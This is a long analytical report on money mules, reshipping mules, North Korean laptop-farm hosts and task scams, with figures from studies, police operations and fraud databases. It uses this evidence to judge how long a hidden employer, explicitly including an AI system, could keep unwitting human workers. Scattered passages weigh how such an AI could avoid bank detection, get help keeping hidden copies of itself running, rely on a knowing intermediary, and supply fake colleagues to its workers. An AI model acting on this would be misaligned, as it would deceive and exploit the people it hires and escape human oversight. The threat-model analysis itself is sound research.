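The last column reflects an objection from Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers online crime. According to jabenninghoff (2012), in *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, Krebs pointed out that the main victims of this kind of theft are small and medium-sized businesses, which must bear the loss themselves. Florêncio and Herley's 2011 argument covers only American consumers' accounts, so both claims can be true.

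### What the bank sees

Dana sees only one payment in and one payment out, but her bank can compare them with her past behavior and with the accounts at the other end. Its transaction monitoring software might flag any account where most of a large deposit leaves within a day, but this also happens when people pay a deposit on a flat or settle bills on payday. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes how narrow rules miss sophisticated mules, while broad ones overwhelm the bank's analysts with false alarms. The paper's system combines 280 measurements of each customer because no single sign is reliable enough.

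Links between accounts can reveal more than the payments themselves. Ahmad and Deodhar (2026), in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, used data from an Indian retail bank covering 400 million transactions over five years. About 2,400 of the 94,063 labeled accounts (2.6 percent) were confirmed mules. They argue that each transfer through a mule network may look ordinary, but the accounts share addresses and trading partners, and their activity follows a recognizable pattern over time. Most banks still rely largely on fixed rules that miss these connections and patterns.

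Thieves benefit from moving money out of mule accounts quickly. *Following the Fraud*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute in London (Westmore and Owen, 2025), examined £7.2 million that left known mule accounts at Lloyds Bank in the summer of 2024. Nearly 28 percent of the money that came in had gone within 15 minutes, and another 25 percent within the hour. An alert that reaches an analyst more than an hour after the money arrives is therefore too late for more than half of it. Westmore and Owen stress that the figures come from one bank. Lloyds paid for the research.

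A bank can also slow the process by asking questions. In *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), Florêncio and Herley suggest that a mule's bank ask the banks that sent the money to check whether the payments look genuine. They also mention that Chase made customers sign a form stating that they were not forwarding money for somebody else. Such a form protects the bank, but Dana might also realize what her job is when she reads it. If she then signs it anyway, she is no longer simply unwitting.

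### Are mules scarcer than stolen passwords?

Florêncio and Herley use this to explain why stolen passwords were so cheap. A thief with a password can start a transfer, but the bank can reverse it if the customer disowns it. To keep the money, the thief needs a mule to send it on, in the mule's own name, by a payment that cannot be reversed. Thieves can use software to steal thousands of passwords, but recruiters have to persuade mules one at a time. They conclude that the supply of mules limits fraud, so preventing a few password thefts would not reduce it at all.

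Stolen bank logins appear to have far outnumbered the mules available to use them. Researchers watching one network of infected computers found 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. If each mule handled a single transfer, that network alone would have needed about 300,000 mules a year to use them all. Cisco, the network equipment company, claimed in 2010 that there might be up to 10,000 stolen logins for every available mule. Sellers were offering logins for 5 percent or less of the money in the accounts.

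The price is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from advertisements, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published account of anyone observing a completed sale. In earlier work, they attributed low prices to the many cheats in these markets. They also name banks' fraud detection as another possible bottleneck. Its effect is hard to separate from that of a mule shortage, because better detection means each mule moves less money.

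Later evidence suggests that willing people are easy to find. BPFI's *Almost €9.4m laundered through money mule accounts* (2025) reports that 27 percent of 18- to 24-year-olds surveyed in Ireland said they would be likely to consider moving money through their account for someone else. Kingston and colleagues report that 20 of 30 British students handed over their details in response to a mock recruitment message from fellow students. Steve Goddard of Featurespace, which sells fraud detection software, told The Payments Association's *Money mules as a service* that groups now offer mule networks to other criminals as a service.

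The mules' low pay also suggests that they are not in short supply. Florêncio and Herley assumed a commission of 10 percent. The British mules got between £25 and £250 per transaction, if they got anything. One man, who had impaired cognitive skills, sent £5,000 abroad four times and received £25 to £30 each time, or about half a percent. He is an extreme case, and a gang may also have to pay the people who find and manage its mules, but if recruits were scarce, they could normally demand more.

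Accounts that banks trust are harder to get. Some recruiters' posts ask for a "white name", meaning one that sounds English or European. Kingston and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to get accounts that banks are less likely to flag. Around 60 percent of the mule accounts in the Lloyds data were more than a year old, and a fifth were older than five years. The Brussels Times' *Spain arrests dozen suspects in scheme abusing Ukrainian refugee women* describes a gang that opened accounts with Spaniards' personal data, then went to the considerable expense of bringing Ukrainian women to Spain, accompanying them while they opened accounts and sending them home. Police identified 55 victims, whom investigators described as under the suspects' control.

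Fraud has changed too. In an authorized push payment fraud, the criminal tricks victims into sending the money themselves, so nobody has to steal a password, but the criminal still needs an account to receive it. Florêncio and Herley's conclusion therefore still holds, even though part of their reasoning is out of date. However, the scarce resource now seems to be a trusted account rather than a person willing to lend one.

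### What the counts measure

Europol, the EU's police agency, has coordinated international operations against money mules since 2016. The results for 2021 come from European Banking Federation (2021), those for 2022 from the Federation's *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022), and those for 2023 from its *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*. The 2023 figure for prevented losses comes from *More than 2,800 banks and financial institutions take part* (2023), a statement by the Spanish banking association AEB.

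| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mules identified | 18,351 | 8,755 | 10,759 |
| Recruiters identified | 324 | 222 | 474 |
| Arrests | 1,803 | 2,469 | 1,013 |
| Losses prevented | €67.5 million | €17.5 million | €32 million |

These figures come from police campaigns lasting a few months. The 2021 and 2022 operations covered almost the same weeks of autumn, yet in 2022 police found fewer than half as many mules and made over a third more arrests. Mule activity could hardly have changed that much in a year, so the counts probably reflect where police were looking more than how many mules were active. Police found between 23 and 57 mules for every recruiter. One recruiter may manage that many people, or recruiters may be harder to catch because the account is in the mule's name.

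Cifas, a British fraud prevention service, counts cases that its nearly 800 member organizations record in a shared database. Its *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports more than 13,000 muling cases in the first half of 2026, 69 percent more than a year earlier. People under 30 accounted for 57 percent of these cases, and people under 21 for 17 percent.

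The increase may partly reflect members being slow to start using a newly introduced category. The increase implies about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025, but RegTech Analyst's *Fraud rises 6% as identity crime dominates UK cases* reports more than 22,000 for the whole of that year. That leaves over 14,000 for the second half, more than in the six months that followed. Credit Connect's *Young adults account for 64% of cases indicating money mule activity* (2023) gave 17,286 cases for the first half of 2023, under an older and looser definition.

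Lloyds has found more than 160,000 mule accounts since 2018, according to Credit Connect's *Money mule numbers surge among over-40s*. That figure covers only one bank, and one person may hold several accounts. For the United States, Kingston and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that mules hold 0.3 percent of accounts. The estimate comes from BioCatch, a company that sells software for detecting mules.

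The reported ages of mules also vary by source. An Garda Síochána (2026), the Irish police, cites figures from banks that most mule accounts belong to people aged 18 to 24, with some cases involving children as young as 14. Kingston and colleagues put the average age of British mules at 35. The twelve suspects in a Spanish case were aged between 20 and 75, according to The Leader's *Crypto Scam Gang Busted* (2026).

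### How many transfers a mule lasts

None of these counts shows how long a mule keeps working. Westmore and Owen measured how long money stayed in an account, not how long the mule worked, and a five-year-old account may have carried stolen money for a single afternoon. Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, wrote in 2010 that most received a single transfer and were worth slightly less than $10,000 each to the gangs.

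The British interviews show more variety. Simon's bank spotted the first £2,000 at once and closed his account. The man who sent £5,000 abroad managed four transfers. In other cases as much as £40,000 went through over several months. Six volunteers cannot provide an average, but a simple model shows how sensitive the result is to the bank. If the bank stops each transfer with probability *q*, independently of the others, the average number that get through before it acts is

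(1 − *q*) / *q*

A mule completes one transfer on average before being stopped if the bank stops half of all transfers, and four if it stops a fifth. To average 100, a mule would need a bank that stopped only about one in a hundred.

Thieves cannot easily escape this by moving smaller sums. Florêncio and Herley consider a thief who takes $10,000 in a thousand transfers of $10. The thief has an even chance of finishing unnoticed only if the risk of detection on each transfer is below 0.07 percent.

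Some networks have lasted much longer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Euro Cops Bust $47m Money Laundering Operation* describes a Hungarian network that police raided in May 2022. They believed it had been active since September 2020. Ten organizers and about 34 mules had laundered at least €44 million, or roughly €1.3 million per mule. They used companies with no real business, some of them bought through front men. A company can receive large payments without attracting as much attention as Dana would, which supports the argument that a front company is a better disguise than a series of strangers. But nothing in the police account suggests that the mules thought they had ordinary jobs.

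A person may remain useful as a mule after a bank closes their account. Experian, the credit-reporting company that supplied the data for Kingston and colleagues, found that 15 percent of 72,000 identified mules no longer had a current account. The other 85 percent had one, though their banks may watch it more closely.

### How many mules are unwitting

Kingston and colleagues ask whether mules are witting or unwitting but give no percentage, and write that it is often difficult to be certain how much a mule understands. Adam said he "didn't believe it was laundering as such", but also said the red flags were there. Jamie, who started at 15, spoke of greed. Rich thought it sounded like easy money. Most of them seem to have had some reason for suspicion but not to have pursued it far.

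Opinion among investigators has shifted about how much mules know. Andy McDonald, a former head of the Metropolitan Police fraud squad, quotes minutes of a 2012 meeting in which someone said that recruits often did not know they were mules. He thinks many of today's mules know they are involved in crime but consider it minor. According to a statement republished by NoCash, many mule accounts are unused ones that their genuine holders had sold to criminals. This also suggests some awareness, because people who sell a bank account to a stranger can hardly think they are doing a job, even if they may not know what the account is for.

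FF News' *New Research Reveals 65% of UK Money Mules Are Under 30* reports a Cifas finding that 22 percent of British adults thought muling was legal. That mistake about the law differs from Dana's mistake about the facts, since she thought the money was a customer's payment. A person who knows the money is stolen but believes that passing it on is allowed is not an unwitting worker in the sense that matters for a hidden employer, so survey findings like this one are easy to misread.

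A mule's claim of innocence is weak evidence because guilty mules have good reason to make the same claim. A mule who admits to knowing may face prosecution and will find it harder to get a bank account back. Suppose that half of all mules were innocent, and that 95 percent of the innocent and 80 percent of the guilty said they were innocent. The claim would then raise the chance that a mule was innocent only from 50 to about 54 percent. People may also forget doubts they had at the time, and those who agree to an interview may differ from those who don't.

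Messages sent before the account froze would be better evidence, because they would show whether the mule asked where the money came from, what the recruiter answered, and whether the mule then lied to the bank. A researcher could also compare how many mules stop after a warning from their bank with how many stop without one. The mock recruitment of students hints at the effect of a warning: 20 of the 30 handed over their details before watching a film about muling, and only 2 did afterward. But some of the change may have come from students recognizing the exercise, since they had already been through it once.

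### A checkpoint that errands lack

The evidence on money mules supports both sides of the disagreement about hidden employers. Mules are cheap to recruit, as those who expect easy hiring would predict, and many last for only a few transfers, as the doubters would predict. But many of the British mules fully understood what they had been doing only when their bank froze the account and told them. The employer lost them because a victim complained or a computer flagged the money, not because they had seen through the story.

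Most physical errands involve no institution like the bank, which handles all of Dana's work and can lose its own money if it fails to notice the scheme. Someone who photographs a gate or delivers a box may never deal with anyone who sees the rest of the plan or loses anything by missing it. If no victim complains either, such a worker could remain useful for far longer than a mule. How much longer is unknown, because the figures on mules combine the effects of the bank and the worker's own growing suspicion.

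Hidden employers still have to pay people, but a bank looking for mules would probably not notice ordinary wages, because a mule account empties within hours and a worker who receives $25 for an errand spends it on things like groceries. The source of the money matters more. If an AI system paid its workers with stolen funds, the victims' complaints would lead banks to the workers' accounts, and the banks might freeze them as they froze the mules'.

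Money obtained honestly would avoid that problem but would still need an account. A client without a legal identity could not open one, but mules have already sold control of theirs. Simon, for example, registered a company, opened a business account for it and handed over control to a man he barely knew. His bank acted because stolen money arrived. Otherwise, it might have taken much longer to notice that the company's only director had no idea what the company did.

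## Reshipping mules and laptop hosts

Reshipping mules receive goods at home that thieves have bought with stolen cards, then forward them. Unlike a money mule's work, the job does not run through the mule's bank account, so the bank has little chance to stop it. Yet most reshipping mules last only about a month, because the people who hired them stop answering just before the first payday. Laptop hosts, who kept company computers running in their homes for North Korean remote workers, also did simple physical work for people they had often never met. Some lasted for years, but they were paid and knew they were helping with a fraud.

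### How the reshipping trade works

Many online shops stopped shipping to Russia because of card fraud, so a thief there with a stolen American card needs someone with an American address. *Drops for Stuff*, a 2015 study by Hao, Borgolte and colleagues, describes a trade that rents out such people.

An operator sets up a website that looks like a parcel company's and advertises part-time work from home. Applicants upload identity documents, and the operator rents the people it hires, known as mules, to card thieves. A thief buys a camera, for example, and has the shop send it to a mule. The mule opens the parcel, checks and often photographs the contents, repacks them, attaches a prepaid label and takes the parcel to the post office. Mules can contact the operator only through the website, so they have nobody to complain to once the operator deletes their accounts.

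A mule who looks closely has reasons to be suspicious. The parcels arrive in a stranger's name, and the new labels carry a false sender. One label described a new $399 games console as used and worth $90.

One mule's messages show how the job tends to end. On day 2 the mule asked when the first paycheck would come, and on day 30 the operator promised it by the end of Monday. On day 35 the mule, still working and unpaid, asked again. The operator replied that all the remaining packages had to go out first. The mule asked once more on day 36 and got no answer. Hao and colleagues found other complaints like this and no message showing that any mule had been paid.

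### Records from seven reshipping sites

Hao and colleagues, who included an FBI agent and the journalist Brian Krebs, worked with the FBI and US postal inspectors and obtained records from seven reshipping sites dating from 2010 to 2015. Despite their age, the records remain the best inside view of the trade because they come from the operators' own systems and so include mules whom nobody had caught or interviewed.

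Four of the sites had logs of individual parcels:

| Site | Months of records | Parcels | Mules recorded | Card thieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 1,960 | 82 | 49 |
| B | 9 | 1,493 | 8 | 71 |
| C | 9 | 5,996 | 881 | 108 |
| F | 2 | 991 | 53 | 41 |

The mule counts for sites A and B are far too low. About 75 percent of A's parcels and 93 percent of B's are not linked to any mule, possibly because the operators had deleted those mules from the database. Site C had 881 mules in nine months, or nearly 100 a month, so its operator evidently had little trouble recruiting. Its mules handled an average of about seven parcels each. The average at site F was nearly 19, and a few mules there posted more than 50.

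At site A, mules usually got their first parcel within days of signing up, and the parcels stopped after about 30 days. The 30-day figure comes from a chart of about 50 people. It doesn't measure how long a deceived worker takes to notice the deception, because in most cases the operator ended the job. The mule who was still posting parcels on day 35 might have continued for months if the money had arrived.

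A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 20 of every 100 mules left of their own accord in the first 30 days and the operator dropped the other 80. If the operator had kept paying them instead, and people had gone on leaving at the same rate, half of the original 100 would still have been working after

30 × ln(0.5) / ln(0.8) ≈ 93 days

The true share who leave early is unknown, but records like the nearly 14,000 messages Hao and colleagues had from three of the sites could help establish it.

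### Who gets the money

Site A promised its mules $2,500 a month. Its operator charged thieves a share of each item's value, from 25 percent for a baby stroller to as much as 50 percent for an Apple laptop. Site B dealt in cheaper goods and charged a flat $50 to $70 per parcel.

These fees could seldom have covered the promised wage. The average parcel at site C was worth about $825, so a typical mule there handled about $5,600 of goods. Even a 50 percent share would have brought the operator only $2,800. At site B, half the mules posted 14 parcels or more, but 14 parcels would have earned the operator at most $980. Hao and colleagues point out that an operator who never pays can attract more applicants by advertising a high salary at no cost.

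KrebsOnSecurity (2015), Krebs's news website, gives the example of a thief who buys a stolen card for $10 and uses it to order $1,100 of goods. The reshipping operator takes about $550, and the postage label costs about $100. If the goods sell for $1,400 in Russia, the thief makes about $740 and the mule makes nothing.

Operators also had to check work from a distance. If a mule stole a parcel, the thief using the service could get the next shipment free or up to 15 percent of the item's value. Thieves could pay extra for a mule nobody else used, and eight of 47 mules in one set of records from site A worked for a single thief. If the police seized a parcel, the operator called it an "act of God" and paid nothing.

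### The $1.8 billion estimate

Hao and colleagues estimated that reshipping fraud was worth $1.8 billion a year. They used a method that ecologists use to count animals. If researchers mark some fish, return them to a lake and find very few of them in a second catch, the lake probably holds a lot of fish. The estimated total is

*N* = (*a* × *b*) / *m*

where *a* and *b* are the sizes of the two catches and *m* is the number of fish that appear in both. Here the catches were cardholders whom thieves had defrauded through sites A and C during the same seven months. There were 761 at site A and 3,569 at site C, and three people appeared in both lists. That gives about 905,000 victims in seven months, or 1.55 million a year. The average loss at site C was $1,157 per cardholder, which brings the total to $1.8 billion.

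The estimate depends on three people, so its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about $0.6 billion to $8.7 billion. The method also assumes that both sites drew on the same pool of stolen cards. If their customers bought cards from different sellers, few names would overlap even if the total were modest.

Hao and colleagues think their number of victims is probably too low, since thieves hold details of far more stolen cards than that. But most of those cards may never be used to buy goods for reshipping. The researchers estimate that individual sites earn between $1.8 million and $7.3 million a year, so a total of $1.8 billion would require roughly 250 to 1,000 sites of that size. Fewer sites would be needed if some were much larger, and one or more operations reportedly handled close to 50,000 parcels a year.

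### Where someone could stop the parcels

At the three sites whose labels the researchers could read, at least 85 percent of parcels went to Moscow and its surroundings, often to a small number of addresses. Such parcels could be caught even if the mule never becomes suspicious. Hao and colleagues suggest that postal inspectors concentrate on those destinations before the parcels leave the United States. The shops that lose most could pay for the extra inspections. Shipping companies could also look for accounts that buy labels for many unrelated senders. Another sign is that somebody in Russia keeps tracking a parcel sent from an American shop to an American home.

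Some mules became suspicious at the post office counter, when clerks asked where they had got their labels. Thieves had been paying for the labels with stolen cards, and shipping companies had begun to notice. Operators apparently saw the clerks' questions as a threat to their business, so they banned such labels and fined thieves up to $1,000 for using them.

### SWAT USA Drop

Newer evidence suggests that the trade changed little after 2015. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reported that someone had hacked SWAT USA Drop, a reshipping service based in Russia that had operated under various names for almost ten years. Screenshots from the security firm Hold Security showed that SWAT listed more than 1,200 mules in the United States. If that number stayed steady and each mule left after a month, SWAT needed more than 14,000 recruits a year.

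One of them, a young man from Maryland named Kareem, had found the job on an online job board. He had been forwarding iPads and Apple Watches for several weeks and was a few days from his first payday when KrebsOnSecurity told him he would probably not be paid. SWAT's control panel used the heading "Going to die" for mules in his position and for those who had quit.

SWAT's accounts show how it managed people it never met. It paid contractors to send mules fake jewelry to see whether the mules would steal it. It also sent some mules to collect legal documents for new front companies, so a person hired to post parcels could end up helping to set up the next scheme. Each of the two owners routinely made more than $100,000 a month.

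KrebsOnSecurity says the mules take part "knowingly or unwittingly" but gives no figures for either group. In a comment below the article, Krebs wrote that most seemed to want easy money and were "not asking too many questions". This is an experienced reporter's impression, but it matches what many former money mules have said about themselves.

### Keeping laptops running for North Korea

North Korea earns money through thousands of computer specialists who work under false names, either abroad or from inside the country. When one of them gets a remote job at an American company, the company usually posts a laptop to the employee's supposed home. Someone in the United States has to receive it, switch it on and keep it connected so that the worker can control it from abroad. American investigators call a house full of such computers a laptop farm.

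Christina Chapman ran one of the largest known laptop farms. According to the Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Christina Chapman*, a stranger approached her on LinkedIn in March 2020 and asked her to "be the U.S. face" of a company. She worked for the scheme from October 2020 until October 2023, first in Minnesota and later in Arizona. She set up laptops, reconnected workers who had been locked out, forged signatures on paychecks, and shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad. *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* (Gerut, 2025) reports that she became so busy she hired two assistants.

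Most of this took patience and ordinary computer skills, but someone had to be there in person. One worker told Chapman that he could not complete a setup because the laptop had to restart several times, which would cut off his remote connection. An AI system that had hidden copies of itself on other people's computers might need the same kind of help, although keeping about 90 laptops running in a house is a much smaller task than running a data center.

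Kejia Wang, who lived in New Jersey, supervised a separate group of at least five people who together hosted hundreds of computers between 2021 and October 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. He knew that one of the organizers, a former classmate, was North Korean, and he traveled to China twice in 2023 to discuss the scheme. According to the Justice Department's indictment (2025), one host in California recruited a sibling and a serving member of the US military with a security clearance.

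### What the hosts knew

Chapman told the FBI she did not know North Korea was involved. According to WYSU (2025), a public radio station, her lawyers said she did not understand at first that the work was illegal, and that once she did, she continued in order to pay for her mother's medical treatment. If so, she was an unwitting worker only at the start.

Her messages show that she understood the legal risk long before the scheme ended. In June 2022 she worried that she could go to prison if her bank account attracted the government's attention. In August 2023 she asked the workers to find someone else to fill in their federal employment forms, because she could also go to prison for falsifying them, but she offered to keep sending the forms. She knew that her clients were foreigners using other people's names. That made her a knowing participant in fraud, even if she never learned which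 country they served.

The Wang indictment makes the same distinction. It alleges that Kejia Wang and another host, Zhenxing Wang, both knew the workers were abroad and using false identities, but that only Kejia Wang knew they worked for North Korea.

Chapman's assistants knew less than she did. In September 2023 a worker asked her to have someone pick up his ID badge from an aerospace company. She said she would send an assistant, but warned him that her assistants "don't know that you guys use 'borrowed identities'." When he admitted he was not the man named on the badge, she objected that he was asking her to involve an assistant in something illegal. Three weeks later, after discussing payment for the assistant's trip, she received $200.

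### How the laptop farms ended

FBI agents searched Chapman's home in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops. She had put a note on each one showing the company and false identity it belonged to. She deleted about ten Skype conversations when she realized what was happening, Gerut reports, but investigators still had hundreds of other messages and payment records. A year later, agents searched eight places in three states and shut down Wang's group.

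Employers had caught some of the remote workers earlier. One worker missed out on a contract job with the US immigration agency because it required fingerprints. Another joined meetings at a different federal agency but could do little more than introduce himself, and the agency dismissed him within a week. Each time, the scheme lost a job or the chance of one, but Chapman kept hosting the other laptops. The employers were checking their supposed employees and had no particular reason to ask who else lived at the address.

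In February 2025 Chapman pleaded guilty to three charges under an agreement that proposed 94 to 111 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme That Illegally Generated $17 Million*. A judge gave her 102 months, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). In April 2026 Kejia Wang received 108 months and Zhenxing Wang received 92 months. The other eight people charged with them were still free.

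### A month without pay or years with it

| | Reshipping mules | Laptop hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Usual or known duration | About a month | Three years for Chapman |
| Skill | Packing and posting | Basic computer support |
| Pay | Up to $2,500 a month promised, usually nothing paid | About $4,900 a month on average for Chapman |
| Knowledge | Ranged from innocence to strong suspicion | The convicted hosts knew of the fraud, but not always of North Korea |
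| Usual ending | The operator cut contact | Police searched the house |

The most obvious explanation for why laptop hosts lasted longer than reshipping mules is that the North Korean workers paid them, and could afford to because they kept earning wages through the laptops. Chapman's fees came to $176,850, about 1 percent of the $17.1 million the scheme earned. In Wang's group, six people shared nearly $700,000 out of about $5 million. A hidden employer with steady income would have the same reason to keep a useful helper, while a reshipping operator gains more by finding someone new.

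But the comparison is skewed toward long-running schemes, because prosecutors are more likely to pursue large ones, and a scheme usually needs time to become large. A host who gave up after two weeks may never appear in an indictment. Chapman's arrangement lasted three years, but that is a poor guide to how long most last.

The hosts also differ from the mules in what they knew. Chapman could stay for three years partly because she had accepted the illegality and no longer needed a believable story. The mules show that many people will do repetitive physical work for a stranger for a month on only a promise of pay. Neither case shows how long an innocent person would continue if the pay arrived on time.

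Chapman's assistants may be closer to what a hidden employer would want. They worked for a person they could see, who handled the awkward questions and kept the rest of the scheme from them. An AI system could try to copy this by paying one person who is willing to break the law and letting that person hire others who don't know about the scheme. The AI system would then depend heavily on that one person. Chapman's whole laptop farm stopped at once when agents arrived at her house.

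## Task scams and trust in a faceless employer

A task scam is a fake online job that shows the worker growing earnings and then asks for deposits. Reshipping operators keep their workers' wages, but task scammers persuade workers to pay them. Victims follow detailed instructions, sometimes for weeks, from an employer they know only through messages.

### From the first message to the refused withdrawal

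Pitumpe and Rahmati (2026), in *Anansi*, studied these jobs by having a language model pose as an applicant. They monitored the conversations and stepped in when the model's replies sounded artificial. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they contacted 7,028 scammers' phone numbers and got answers from 1,901.

The job usually begins with an unexpected text or WhatsApp message. The sender claims to have found the recipient's résumé on a site like Indeed and offers $250 to $500 a day for simple remote work. If the recipient replies, the recruiter passes them to a "trainer", who may be a forced worker in a scam compound. After 30 to 60 minutes of training, the worker registers on a website that imitates a real company's and starts doing tasks. About two-thirds of the tasks in the study involved rating products, and the rest involved liking YouTube videos or taking screenshots of app store pages.

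After 20 to 40 tasks, the website shows the worker's earnings. The scammers often send a real payment, typically $3 to $15. Then the worker reaches a set of tasks that requires a deposit. The scammers return the first small deposits with a profit, but gradually ask for larger ones, such as $100, $300 and then $800 or more. When the worker tries to withdraw the money, the scammers ask for one more payment, then blame a technical problem or stop answering.

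The scammers rely heavily on stock messages. One opening message appeared 600 times with different names and brands, and the same line about recording the training session appeared in 113 conversations. When the researchers contacted scammers from phones the scammers had never messaged, the scammers replied as if to new recruits. An AI system could easily manage workers this way, but only because it doesn't matter how well they do the tasks.

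### A worked ledger

Suppose Ruth accepts one of these jobs. The amounts below are invented, but the payout and the first three deposits are consistent with those Pitumpe and Rahmati found.

| What happens | Balance shown on the website | Total Ruth has received | Total Ruth has paid | Ruth's real gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She registers and completes 40 tasks | $70 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| She withdraws $15 | $55 | $15 | $0 | +$15 |
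| She deposits $100 and gets $120 back | $55 | $135 | $100 | +$35 |
| She deposits $300 and "earns" $145 | $500 | $135 | $400 | −$265 |
| She deposits $800 and "earns" $400 | $1,700 | $135 | $1,200 | −$1,065 |
| She pays a "refundable" $1,200 to unlock withdrawals | $2,900 | $135 | $2,400 | −$2,265 |
| The website refuses the withdrawal | $2,900 | $135 | $2,400 | −$2,265 |

The scammers spend only $35 of their own money to win Ruth's trust, because the other $100 they send her was already hers. She then pays them another $2,300.

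Losses vary widely. Alabama Political Reporter's *Employment scams have surged in Alabama, Better Business Bureau warns* (2026) describes an Anniston resident who received $20 for watching and liking YouTube videos, then lost $100. The scammers had promised a 30 percent commission and a $1,000 signing bonus.

### Why people keep paying

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Paying to get paid* (2024) notes that many people reported small early payouts, which increased their trust in the employer. But a $15 payout is weak evidence of honesty if scammers also make such payments. Sending the money can also require another deceived worker. Some of the payment services involved check their customers' identities, so Pitumpe and Rahmati suspect that scammers use stolen or forged documents, or money mules with genuine accounts.

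A sunk cost is money or effort already spent that cannot be recovered. By the time Ruth sees the request for $800, she has lost $265 whatever she does next, so that loss should not affect her decision. People often find it hard to ignore such a loss, because stopping means admitting that the money is gone.

Ruth could keep paying without making this mistake, however. Let *p* be the chance she gives that the job is genuine, *D* the new deposit, *B* the balance already shown and *C* the promised commission. If the job is genuine, she gets all three amounts, and if it is fake she gets nothing. On average, paying makes her better off when

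*p*(*B* + *D* + *C*) > *D*

Paying the $300 deposit makes sense only if Ruth thinks the job is at least 60 percent likely to be genuine. The threshold is 47 percent for the $800 deposit and 41 percent for the final $1,200. As her balance grows, Ruth can therefore decide to pay more even while becoming less sure that the job is real. Her mistake is to think the chance that the employer is honest is anywhere near 41 percent.

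If a worker hesitates, the scammers may add them to a group chat. According to the FTC, supposedly experienced workers there tell newcomers how much they have made. Pitumpe and Rahmati saw groups that seemed to have hundreds of members posting screenshots of finished tasks. They think most members were bots but did not prove it. When real colleagues compare notes, as Appen's transcribers did in Kakuma, they can threaten a hidden employer. Workers can take their doubts to fake colleagues without creating that risk, and an AI system could supply those colleagues cheaply.

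Little direct evidence shows which of these pressures matters most. Anagha, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams*, surveyed people connected with an Indian university, 37 of whom had encountered a suspicious job offer. Of the 15 who said that the time or effort they had already invested influenced them strongly, 60 percent paid, compared with 32 percent of the other 22. A gap that large could easily be due to chance in such a small group, and only 12 of the 37 offers were task scams. Being influenced by other people's apparent success did not predict payment.

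In the survey's clearest result, four of the 11 people who felt time pressure paid, and none of the other 26 did. But that makes four payers in total, while the sunk-cost figures imply 16. The study does not explain the difference, so neither result is strong evidence.

Some victims also had doubts but did not act on them. Roger Grimes of the security firm KnowBe4 said that most of the job-scam victims he had talked to felt something was off (Munis, 2026, *Job scams are getting more sophisticated, and they're costing Americans millions*). The work itself can be a warning, because the FTC says it is illegal to pay people to rate or like things online. A worker might therefore suspect that they are helping a company cheat its customers without realizing that the company is cheating them.

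### How the FTC counted task scams

The FTC's database groups task scams with other job scams, so its analysts had to estimate the number of task scams. They drew a random sample of 500 job-scam reports for each year from 2020 to 2024, leaving out reports that did not describe what had happened. They read the 2,500 reports and decided which were about task scams, then multiplied the share of task scams in each year's sample by that year's total number of job-scam reports.

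The 2020 sample contained no task scams. Their share was 0.6 percent in 2021, 1.6 percent in 2022, 5.6 percent in 2023 and 38.8 percent in the first half of 2024. These shares gave estimates of about 5,000 reports in all of 2023 and about 20,000 in the first six months of 2024, an eightfold increase in the monthly rate.

Sampling error cannot explain the rise. The 2023 estimate is based on 28 reports, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3,200 to 6,800, while the interval for the first half of 2024 runs from roughly 17,800 to 22,200. The method assumes that task scams were as common among reports without a description as among those with one, which nobody could check. News coverage may also have encouraged more victims to report the scams.

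The FTC cites research in which only 4.8 percent of mass-market fraud victims complained to a Better Business Bureau or a government body. At that rate, 20,000 task scam reports in six months would represent about 417,000 victims. The rate for task scams could be quite different, since people who lose thousands of dollars may be more likely to complain than those who lose $20.

### Newer figures

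The newer FTC figures cover job scams as a whole. Americans reported losing $90 million to them in 2020 and $501 million in 2024. In the first half of 2025, they reported losing almost $300 million, and the number of reports rose 19 percent from a year earlier, according to *FTC data confirms job offer text scams are 4 times more common* (Merritt, 2025). Losses were $223 million in the first half of 2024, which leaves about $278 million for the second half of that year. Losses were still growing in early 2025, but probably more slowly.

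These totals do not show whether task scams were still spreading. ConsumerAffairs' *Employment scams are surging. Here's how to recognize the most common schemes* still used the FTC's estimate of nearly 40 percent and applied it to all of 2024, although the sample covered only the first half of the year.

The Better Business Bureau (BBB), a network of organizations that collects complaints about businesses in the United States and Canada, published a study of employment scams in 2026. The Bossier Press-Tribune's *BBB Employment Scams Study Reveals Soaring Numbers* (2026) gives the main findings, and the Alabama Political Reporter gives the median loss for task scams.

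| BBB figures | Reports | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| All job scams, 2023 | 10,348 | $2,000 |
| All job scams, 2024 | 11,748 | $1,500 |
| All job scams, 2025 | 23,234 | $1,000 |
| Task scams only | Over 600 | $2,300 |

Task scams are easy to confuse with job scams as a whole. The rise from 11,748 to 23,234 covers all job scams, but News 12, a New York broadcaster, presented it as a rise in task scams.

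Even if all 600 task-scam reports came from 2025, they would make up only 2.6 percent of that year's job-scam reports, far below the FTC's 38.8 percent. The BBB may have used a narrower definition, since its summary refers to task scams in which fraudsters impersonated popular companies. Evey Owen, a BBB vice president in Alabama, said task scams were driving much of the increase in job scams, which would be impossible if there were only about 600, because total reports rose by 11,486 in a year. The 600 is therefore probably a count of clear examples rather than an estimate of how common task scams are.

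Researchers can also use payment records to measure the damage. Pitumpe and Rahmati traced $12.3 million to 354 cryptocurrency wallets whose addresses scammers had given them. Some of the wallets were linked to websites posing as cryptocurrency mining companies, so part of the money may have come from investment scams.

### Clicks that nobody needs

Victims of task scams, like reshipping mules, follow instructions from an employer they have never met. Merritt mentions a writer who worked at a scam job for weeks without pay. A hidden employer that paid its workers would need less trust from them than a task scammer does, because it would not need their money.

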